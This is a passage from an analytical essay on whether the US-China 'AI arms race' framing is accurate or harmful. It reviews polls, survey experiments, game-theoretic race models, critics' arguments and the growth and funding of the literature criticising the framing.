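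There is also reason to doubt the effect was real. The common-humanity group had read the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, and its support for military investment did not fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, but the result could also be chance. With three messages and two statements, there were six comparisons, so even if no message had any effect, there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual statistical test.

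The nationalist message had no detectable effect on responses to either statement. This doesn't show that race talk has no effect on the public, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment tested only the effect of a further argument on people who already believed in a race or had at least just read about one. They might have answered differently if the opening text had said only that both countries were investing in AI.

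Some participants may have read even more about the race beforehand. The same survey asked each participant about five AI problems picked at random from a list of 13, and 766 people got one headed "U.S.-China arms race". Its description is almost identical to the warning in the war-risk message. If YouGov asked the questions in the order the report prints them, more than a third of participants, including some of the control group, had already seen that warning. This would have made the message look weaker than it was.

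The two statements were meant to oppose each other, but people's answers to them were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people apparently saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a shorter account of the same results, suggests that campaigners who want cooperation would have to explain that military investment makes it less likely.

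Each participant also rated either American or Chinese AI research. Of those who rated the United States, 46 per cent put it above average or best in the world, while 53 per cent of those who rated China said the same. So by 2018 Americans already leaned towards thinking that China was ahead, which the researchers considered mistaken.

### Safety or staying ahead of China

Several pollsters have since asked Americans to weigh AI safety rules against the lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll by Change Research that made registered voters choose between the two. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats and independents did, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

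The article also cites a survey of 1,741 voters from 5 to 18 February 2026, which is easy to confuse with the April survey that produced the result about China. The February survey was about how people expected AI to affect their own lives. Seventy per cent expected their lives to be somewhat or very different within five years, and more of those people expected the change to be bad (43 per cent) than good (25 per cent).

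When an earlier Change Research survey, in March 2025, made voters choose, a majority also preferred stricter safety rules, even if these made American companies less competitive. But most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

The exact wording matters in a question like this, and Swartz only paraphrases his. Napolitan News Service (2026) published the text of a similar question from a poll that RMG Research ran for it in March. Voters were asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". Limited regulation worried 43 per cent of voters more, and strict regulation worried 33 per cent more. The 43 per cent is short of a majority, but voters could also decline to choose. Among those who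 did choose, 57 per cent were more worried about limited regulation, so the two polls may not differ much.

Groups that favour regulation have found stronger support for it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, and voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever they were an option. The institute campaigns for such rules, but pairing policies with their strongest objections is a fair test. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear losing work to AI. More respondents supported safeguards than said leading China in technology was important.

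When pollsters ask about American leadership on its own, people say they want it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 per cent of adults said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

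The parties differ more over how to deal with other countries. When Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate with them on AI or act independently, Democrats and Republicans gave opposite answers. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5 per cent thought AI would have a positive effect on relations with Beijing.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
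| Change Research (Swartz) | 23–28 March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Majority for stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive |
| Napolitan News Service | 9–10 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 43% more worried about limited regulation, 33% about strict rules that might help China |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Majority for stricter rules, even if China may take the lead |
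| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 6 in 10 Democrats would coordinate with other countries, 6 in 10 Republicans would act alone, independents split evenly |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards beat every alternative |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 22% think American leadership in AI is not too or not at all important |

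The polls are good evidence against the claim that voters want to beat China at any cost, but weaker evidence that race language has no effect. The Napolitan question mentioned only that China "might" become the world leader in AI, a much milder prospect than the military domination that Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner fear. A question that described military domination might get different answers. The question also always mentioned China, so nobody can tell how many people would have chosen strict rules if it had not.

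### The experiment that is needed

Researchers ran large survey experiments on AI in 2025 and 2026, but none seems to have varied the race wording. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and its economic effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment, and the positive account lowered support for regulation. A short text can therefore change what people want the government to do about AI, and the same method would work for testing the effect of race wording.

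An experiment could test the effect of the wording by giving everyone the same facts about American and Chinese AI. One group would read that the two countries were in an "arms race", another that they were competing, and a third that both were developing the technology. All three groups would then answer the same questions about safety rules, military spending, an agreement with China and slowing development.

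The researchers should also ask people to estimate how likely China would be to hold back if the United States did. In the stag hunt, a warning leads a country to race by lowering this estimate. If the words "arms race" lowered the estimate while the facts stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that talk can help start a race.

When opinion is about evenly split, each group needs roughly 3.9 divided by the square of the difference the researchers want to detect, which gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of three percentage points, like the one Zhang and Dafoe found, that is 3.9 divided by 0.0009, or about 4,300 people per group. With 500 in each group, they would have the same chance only if the difference were about nine points or more. Comparing just the "arms race" text with the neutral one would take fewer people than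 Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

One paragraph in a survey is also much less exposure than years of headlines, and its effect may fade within weeks, so the researchers should question the same people again later. They should try the texts on congressional staff and Chinese readers too, since the fear that matters most in the stag hunt is that of the people who decide. Zhang and Dafoe said in 2019 that they planned to survey people in China. Samples of officials would be small, so they could reveal only large effects. But if the wording made no difference to voters, critics of race language would have to show that it affects governments.

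## The arguments against the race framing, and the replies

Critics of race language have objections that do not depend on what voters think. They argue that AI is not a weapon, that the contest has no finish line, that racing leads people to cut corners on safety, and that talk of a race can cause one. These objections do not fit together easily, because racing is most dangerous if somebody could win, and many of the same critics doubt that anyone could.

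### A technology with many uses

An arms race is a competition in weapons, and most AI is not a weapon. Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of military technology, made this objection in 2019 in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article subtitled "The AI 'arms race' isn't one". The philosopher Peter Asaro asked in the same year what an AI arms race was supposed to be. Their view has become common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI has such broad uses, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

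Countries gain from weapons and from general-purpose technologies in different ways. A government may have a great deal to fear from a rival that gets a new weapon first. With something like electricity, a country can buy or copy the invention, and it does well if its factories and offices learn to use it. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe to suggest that if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, a country need not be at the technological forefront to remain competitive. An essay published by the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) similarly advises countries to secure a place in international production networks and repair the weak points in their AI infrastructure.

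Paul Scharre denies that there is an arms race even in military AI, where the case for one is strongest. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the Pentagon's budget at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", won by the side whose organizations learn to use the technology. But budget share is a poor test, because software is cheap and small budgets can grow fast. The Pentagon's requests for AI rose by about 30 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024, the kind of growth Michael Wallace looked for when he counted arms races. China publishes no comparable figure, so nobody can apply his test to both sides.

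The best reply to Roff and Asaro is to keep the word "race" but drop "arms". Countries can race for a technology that is not a weapon, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in space, partly for prestige. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, concluded that there is a clearly recognizable competition over AI, but not a classic arms race. In 2025, writing with Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter, they described it as a "geopolitical innovation race".

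PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a summary from Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, describes an innovation race as a middle ground between an arms race and ordinary innovation. In such a race, governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security and mix economic and security interests with a concern for status. They have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them. Schmid and Mahlberg's *AI for border control* lists four things that set an innovation race apart from the other two: what each side stands to gain or lose, who takes part, why they do, and how society shapes the technology. The gains and losses are the clearest difference from an arms race, because a rival's new drug can also cure a country's own patients, whereas a rival's better missile makes that country less safe.

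This reply is sound, but anyone who accepts it concedes much of what the critics want and can no longer assume that every Chinese advance endangers Americans. An official who wants to block a sale or a research partnership then has to name the danger, as the Commerce Department did in 2022 when it cited the military uses of advanced chips.

### No finish line

The AI Action Plan says America must win the AI race just as it won the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the space race had a clear end, when Americans planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI competition has none because each side keeps adding capabilities. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable the other, whether by conquering it, by destroying its AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation.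 Arbel and Tokson think officials should tell the public if they have this in mind.

They also argue that a leader helps its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but competitors could see that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Google had also helped a competitor in 2017, when it published the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used that design to overtake Google.

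Some technologies do not leak this way. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the makers of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept theirs too. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads rest on factories and on skills that nobody can write down, while AI spreads through papers, online access and researchers who change jobs. But the most capable AI needs chips made with those same machines. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* finds that AI capabilities spread quickly, but that a few bottlenecks in equipment and supply still limit work at the frontier. Leaks are therefore a better reason to doubt a permanent lead in software than to doubt one in computing power.

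A stronger reply is that AI might improve itself. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, the first country to have such systems might keep increasing its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding programs do for AI companies. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity, where China may have the advantage. (They claim that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has, but it added only about a third as much.) They conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential growth.

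That exception matters a great deal. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, and AI's abilities double every seven months. The leader is then twice as able as the follower. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader will double its abilities seven times before the follower's systems begin to improve themselves. It will then be 128 times as able, though still only seven months ahead. The follower catches up only when the leader's progress slows, and nobody knows when that would be.

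Even a lead of that size might not be decisive. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have it.
- The United States can get it soon enough, in present conditions, to justify the cost.
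- Trying is America's best choice even if its rivals respond.

He thinks the weakest claim is that America can get it soon enough. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and still did not get its way. He adds that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would be a far bigger advantage than any the United States had in those wars. The dispute then depends on whether superintelligence could disable an opponent's nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy American cities has not lost. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Neither view can be tested yet.

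The Manhattan Trap accepts for the sake of argument that the winner would dominate the world, and argues that this has three implications for the race. Rivals would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready. AI would have to improve very fast, leaving little time to learn to control it. Whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

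The paper finds only three ways to escape the danger of an attack, and each has a flaw. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then America has no need to race. America could hide its project, but it would have to conceal a vast amount of equipment and electricity use. China might not attack if it thinks it may win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety.

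An attack is less likely than this suggests. "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" notes that officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's seemingly harmless computers. That would change if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Still, anyone who defends racing by predicting a decisive victory also has to accept that the race would be more dangerous than an ordinary competition.

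### Cutting corners

Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making AI systems do what people intend. Critics fear that a race will make this kind of thinking normal.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a level of ability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, ability minus precautions, builds the AI first. The winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with precautions of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

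A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe AI depends on the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a rival's success is as good to the team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose abilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Suppose they turn out to be 1.2 and 0.8.

If neither team knows any of this, each expects to win half the time. A team that lowered its precautions by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore take complete precautions, and there is no disaster.

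If each team knows only its own ability, each sets its precautions at half that ability. A weak team will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking fewer precautions. The stronger team wins with precautions of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

Disaster becomes more likely if each team knows the other's ability as well as its own. The weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would abandon every precaution rather than lose, and doing so would give it a score of 0.8. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its own precautions to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60 per cent.

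These are the average risks across all the abilities the teams could have, calculated from the paper's formulas. The other rows show the risks with less enmity or more teams.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own ability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

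Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects because, in their model, a race is safer with less enmity and fewer teams. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, though this can be safer than each team knowing only its own if enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill.

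This seems to contradict Belfield and Ruhl, who advise policymakers to examine claims of a race "dispassionately and rationally" and to gather as much intelligence as they can. Both can be right because they concern different facts. Every team in the model is already racing, so none can discover that it has no rival. A government that learns it has no rival has no race to win, and so no reason to skimp on safety. The Allies, for example, would have gained from studying German physics journals more closely in 1942.

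The danger in the model comes from learning that a real rival is close. If the weaker team's ability were 0.2, the stronger team would have a lead of 1 and could take complete precautions. If it were 1.1, the stronger team would cut its precautions to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent. Before a government starts competing, it should therefore find out whether a rival is trying at all, and it should think hard before announcing how close the contest is. AI companies already publish test scores with each new model, so except for unreleased models, they are near the case in which every team knows the others' abilities.

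Some specialists in international security would disagree, because uncertainty can also frighten governments into rash decisions. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in "Racing toward clarity" (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether the greater danger is the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself. The model cannot settle this, because it leaves out war.

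The race model also assumes that someone wins, which Arbel and Tokson deny. If there is no finish line, a company that delays a model for safety tests loses some customers rather than everything, so it has less reason to gamble. Arbel and Tokson can still object that race talk gives companies an excuse to neglect safety, but they cannot rely on the race model's worst results, which assume that the winner takes everything.

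The strongest reply to the safety argument is that a lead gives the leading team time to take precautions. The model supports this up to a point, because a team that is far enough ahead takes complete precautions even when every team has full information. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race objects to his assumptions that China would not attack before the United States had finished, and that an American government would want to use its lead for safety, when the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. A simpler problem is that the model takes each team's lead as given, while real countries try to increase theirs. Two countries cannot both increase their lead over each other, and if they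 work equally hard, they will use up time and money without either gaining room for safety.

### Talking a race into being

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one. Both the race and the talk can lead people to neglect safety and can make conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. They expect the security dilemma to keep the race going once it has started.

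The critics' best example is the 2024 recommendation of a new Manhattan Project by the commission that advises Congress on China. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz adds that the original project was secret, while anyone in Beijing could read the commission's report. If Chinese leaders took it seriously, it could cause the race that the commission claimed to be responding to.

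Talk of a race is less likely to start one than the critics suggest, judging by their own numbers. The Manhattan Trap gives an example in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, but if racing is as bad for everyone as the critics say, and both governments know it, a few alarming speeches should not be enough to start a race. Talk does more damage if the payoffs are closer, or if each government doubts that the other understands the danger.

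The record also counts against a strong form of the argument. Americans have talked about a race with China since 2017, and there is still little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Actions probably matter more than words. Stalin ordered his crash programme after Hiroshima, and a real American Manhattan Project for AI would be harder for Beijing to ignore than a report that recommended one.

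The usual reply is that a rival may race whatever anyone says. In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace, a researcher who disputes the arms race comparison, described the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will take its place. This reply has some historical support. Hitler did not rearm because of British speeches, and Soviet physicists had proposed military uses of atomic energy before they knew of any American bomb. Playing down a rival can also do harm, as McNamara's mistake about Soviet missiles in 1965 showed.

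This is a good argument for watching China closely and preparing in case it races, but a weaker one for announcing that China is already racing. The Manhattan Trap suggests a conditional commitment, in which one country promises to hold back as long as the other does. A country that makes this promise warns its rival that it would respond to racing, without claiming that the rival has started.

It is difficult to check that a rival is keeping its side of an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to train their most capable models as to serve ordinary customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware,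 which would make any agreement harder to police.

### Other descriptions

Some critics keep the word "race" but dispute that the racers would benefit. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI companies are going fast and say they are racing, but argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Her title recalls the wooden horse that the Trojans pulled into their own city. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. These phrases suit people who think loss of control is likely, but people who think it is unlikely will hear them as another exaggeration.

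Arbel and Tokson want the United States to aim for leadership in AI that is useful, reliable and safe, and to weigh the costs and benefits of rules for AI as it does for medicines and cars. They think it could still invest in chip design, data centres and power stations. This is the easiest alternative for American politicians to adopt, since it lets them promise that their country will be ahead, but the same promise may not reassure Beijing. Hatz describes research which found that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

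Other writers compare AI with electricity or telecommunications. An anthology led by Harding (2026) at Cambridge collects essays on the limits of the arms race metaphor by people from diplomacy, civil rights, economics and national security. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead of "arms race". The term is accurate, but politicians seem unlikely to use it in speeches.

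Governments have tried some alternatives to the race framing, usually alongside the language of rivalry. Chinese officials describe AI as a general-purpose technology, but they still want China to lead in it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that treated the risks of advanced AI as a shared problem. Washington had tightened its chip controls against China two weeks earlier. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, has the subtitle "The Race That Isn't One". An Austrian research institute published it as part of its cooperation with the country's defence ministry. Austria is not one of the main competitors, so it has little to lose by questioning the race.

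Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these descriptions changes what officials do.

Rivals have sometimes cooperated without changing how they described their rivalry. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. A Chinese loss of control over superintelligence would be a similar danger. But Hatz also describes Jeffrey Ding's study of when the United States managed to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it meant revealing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods may require trust for the same reason, since a company that explains how it controls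 a model may also reveal something about how it built the model.

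## How a body of research formed against the race framing

Scholars began to dispute the description of AI as an arms race almost as soon as it became common. In November 2017, two weeks after Eric Schmidt told a Washington audience that China meant to dominate AI, two Cambridge researchers finished what seems to be the first paper devoted to the language of an AI race. Security analysts, China specialists and lawyers later took up the subject, and in June 2026 a Cambridge project published an anthology on it. This literature has not become an academic subfield, and American officials still talk about winning the race.

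### The first papers, 2017 and 2018

Some of the people who helped spread the phrase "AI arms race" wanted to prevent one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in 2013. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, in which they asked whether humanity would start "a global AI arms race". All of them thought a race would be dangerous, but they did not object to the word "race".

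Stephen Cave, who ran Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), wrote a five-page paper about the race framing. CSER studies threats to human survival. People in that field fear that competition will bring powerful AI before anyone can control it, so they worry about talk that encourages competition, whether or not the race is real. The paper shared the best paper prize at a new conference on AI and ethics. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018), the sponsor was the Partnership on AI, an organization of the leading AI companies.

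China specialists also objected because they did not recognize the country described in American speeches. In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, published "Deciphering China's AI Dream", which put China's overall capacity in AI at about half of America's. The next month Elsa Kania, who had documented the Chinese armed forces' interest in AI, wrote in Defense One that AI could affect security in many ways besides weapons, for example by destroying jobs. But she also warned that China had a strategy for AI and the United States did not.

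Some early sceptics objected only to the idea of a single race. In *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz predicted "many AI arms races" among many countries instead of a contest between two.

### From magazines to journals, 2019 to 2021

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at CNAS, warned in *Killer Apps* (2019), a *Foreign Affairs* article, that the arms race narrative created new risks. Heather Roff and Peter Asaro also published objections that year. In December, Pascal and Hwang (2019) responded in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* to Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate who had said in a televised debate that America was potentially losing the AI race to China.

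Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, then made a stricter case, using Michael Wallace's definition from Cold War research. Wallace looked for military spending that grew by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent 5 billion dollars on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, and concluded that there was no arms race. Wallace's test, however, concerns the growth of spending rather than its size.

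Scharre had better evidence for what he wrote about haste. The team developing the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, was under pressure to stay on schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

In 2021 two lawyers, Kimberly Houser and Anjanette Raymond, argued in a Northwestern University journal on technology and intellectual property that people should move beyond the "AI race" narrative. A year later Haydn Belfield, who worked at the same existential risk centre as Ó hÉigeartaigh, drew on the Manhattan Project and the missile gap to warn about mistaken races.

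### The larger wave, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the race had become an argument for specific policies, so more people had a reason to challenge it. Gilad Abiri began *Mutually Assured Deregulation* with the proposed ban on state AI laws and Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He left the question of whether the race was real to the scholars who had already challenged it. Tiffany Li, in the *Villanova Law Review*, proposed cooperation on regulation as a "counter-narrative". Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", this time with evidence from Chinese policy documents.

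Other institutions studied the race without disputing it. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on how a race to AGI might affect international security.

The Cambridge anthology came from Verity Harding, who was head of global public policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020. She told Khalili (2026), in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, that her work had rested on international cooperation, but that while there she gradually noticed people describing AI as a battle between the West and China. She blames this framing on people who sincerely believed that democracies should hold a dangerous technology, and on others who opposed regulation and found China a useful "bogeyman".

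Harding now directs Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project, which published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) on 29 June 2026, after contributors discussed a shorter version at Jesus College in January. The contributors include the academics Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, Diane Coyle, an economist, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, as well as Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, and the two French envoys who worked on the Paris AI summit.

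The contributors do not all want the same thing. Freedman shows how domestic pressures can trap states in competitions they don't need, according to a summary by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), where the project is based. Kono warns from Japan's experience that a country can lose influence by becoming complacent about new technology, which is closer to an argument for competing. Coyle suggests in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the metaphor survives because the leading AI companies are competing for market share, and people mistake this for a competition between nations.

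Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that Harding prefers to compare AI to the space race, which she says shows how diplomacy can turn rivalry into a system of rules. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign a treaty in 1967 that banned nuclear weapons in orbit. But the White House's AI Action Plan also uses the space race as its model, because America won it.

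Many of the contributors come from Britain, France and Japan, and they have their own interest in the question, because a race between two superpowers would force everyone else to choose a side. Harding would like Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain to form a coalition instead. That interest does not make the criticism wrong, but people in Washington are less likely to share this reason for it.

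### A literature or a subfield?

Abiri's footnote on scholars who had challenged the race narrative lists six works, and is the nearest thing to a fair count.

| Year | Author | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Asaro | A law and policy journal at Ohio State University |
| 2021 | Houser and Raymond | A technology law journal at Northwestern University |
| 2021 | Scharre | *Texas National Security Review* |
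| 2025 | Li | *Villanova Law Review* |
| 2025 | Schmid and colleagues | *Geopolitics* |
| 2025 | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Online preprint, later a book chapter |

The list contains only examples, and it leaves out Roff, McInerney and the 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A count that included opinion articles, preprints and the Cambridge essays might reach three dozen. The work is growing, but there seems to be no journal devoted to the subject, and the five published articles in Abiri's footnote appeared in five different journals.

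Authors don't always build on the same earlier work, either. CSET's *Mainframes*, the 2020 study of press coverage, cites Roff as well as Hwang and Pascal, none of whom are on Abiri's list.

Courses are just as scarce. The student paper *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) includes thanks to Allan Dafoe for a seminar called "Global Politics of AI", but the seminar's title suggests a much wider subject than the race framing. The Cambridge meeting in January is the only event that was clearly about the framing. A few people have paid posts, notably Aleksei Turobov, who joined Harding's project full time in 2024.

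The researchers share no method. Some build mathematical models or run surveys, while others study budgets, newspaper articles or statutes. Some say that no arms race exists, and others that one exists and nobody can win it. A subfield can contain such disagreements, but its members usually train students in common methods and answer one another in the same journals, so for now this work is better described as a literature within the larger field of AI and international politics. Money for that larger field is growing. In April 2026 Stanford and the Hoover Institution invited proposals for a new grant programme that covers competition between the United States and China, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026).

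### Who pays

Critics of the race framing often point out that its promoters profit from it, and the same question can be asked of the critics. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cambridge In America*, the foundation gave Harding's project 500,000 dollars in 2023, partly for "field building", and another 600,000 in 2026. The foundation's president, John Palfrey, also wrote for the anthology. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's profile *Verity Harding*, Harding helped found the Partnership on AI and runs a firm that advises chief executives on AI strategy.

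Some organizations have supported people on both sides. Open Philanthropy funded both Transformer and the Georgetown centre linked to the chip controls. CNAS hosted Schmidt's 2017 speech and employs Scharre.

One reply is that the Cambridge grants were small. Scale AI's 2022 Pentagon deal was worth more than 200 times as much as the two combined, although a contract and a research grant pay for different things. A better reply is that the foundation and Liu disclosed the funding, so readers can take it into account.

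A harder problem for the Cambridge project is that it chose its side before it did the research. In April 2024, just as he was starting work, Turobov wrote in *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI* of achieving a "counter-narrative". He planned to look for "common themes and shared narratives" in the policies of international organizations, and two years later he reported finding them.

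*Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 documents from nine international bodies, eight of which it names. The analysis found that the bodies wanted much the same things from AI rules, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers, although talk of a race had suggested they would split into rival camps.

But a search for common themes will usually find some. The UN and the G20 also publish mostly what their members can agree on, and the United States and China belong to both. We can learn from the documents that the two countries can sign similar statements, but little about what either does alone. Turobov accepts that the competition is real. Harding has also said there is "some truth" in the story of a race, according to The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*.

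### A useful argument for Beijing

Chinese state media make some of the same points. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published an attack on America's approach to AI, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). In it, an academic at Fudan University said that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder for countries to agree on common rules, and several of the Cambridge essayists would say the same.

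Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that both sides of the American debate really wanted to hold China back. One predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so.

An argument doesn't become false because the *Global Times* repeats it, and there is little sign that the newspaper took this one from Western scholars, whom neither article mentions. Both criticize only the American side of the race, and Qi cites Stanford's figure of a 2.7 per cent gap as proof that Americans are right to be anxious about their lead. One of her experts called the fear of runaway AI a cover for companies' interests, and researchers on catastrophic risk would strongly disagree with him.

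An American official can still use the overlap to dismiss the critics as repeating Beijing's line. The critics can make that harder by being as frank about China as about the United States. Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, discusses how the competitive argument weakens regulation in both countries. Yaqiu Wang's account of Chinese censorship would also belong in any anthology on the subject.

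### Little effect on policy

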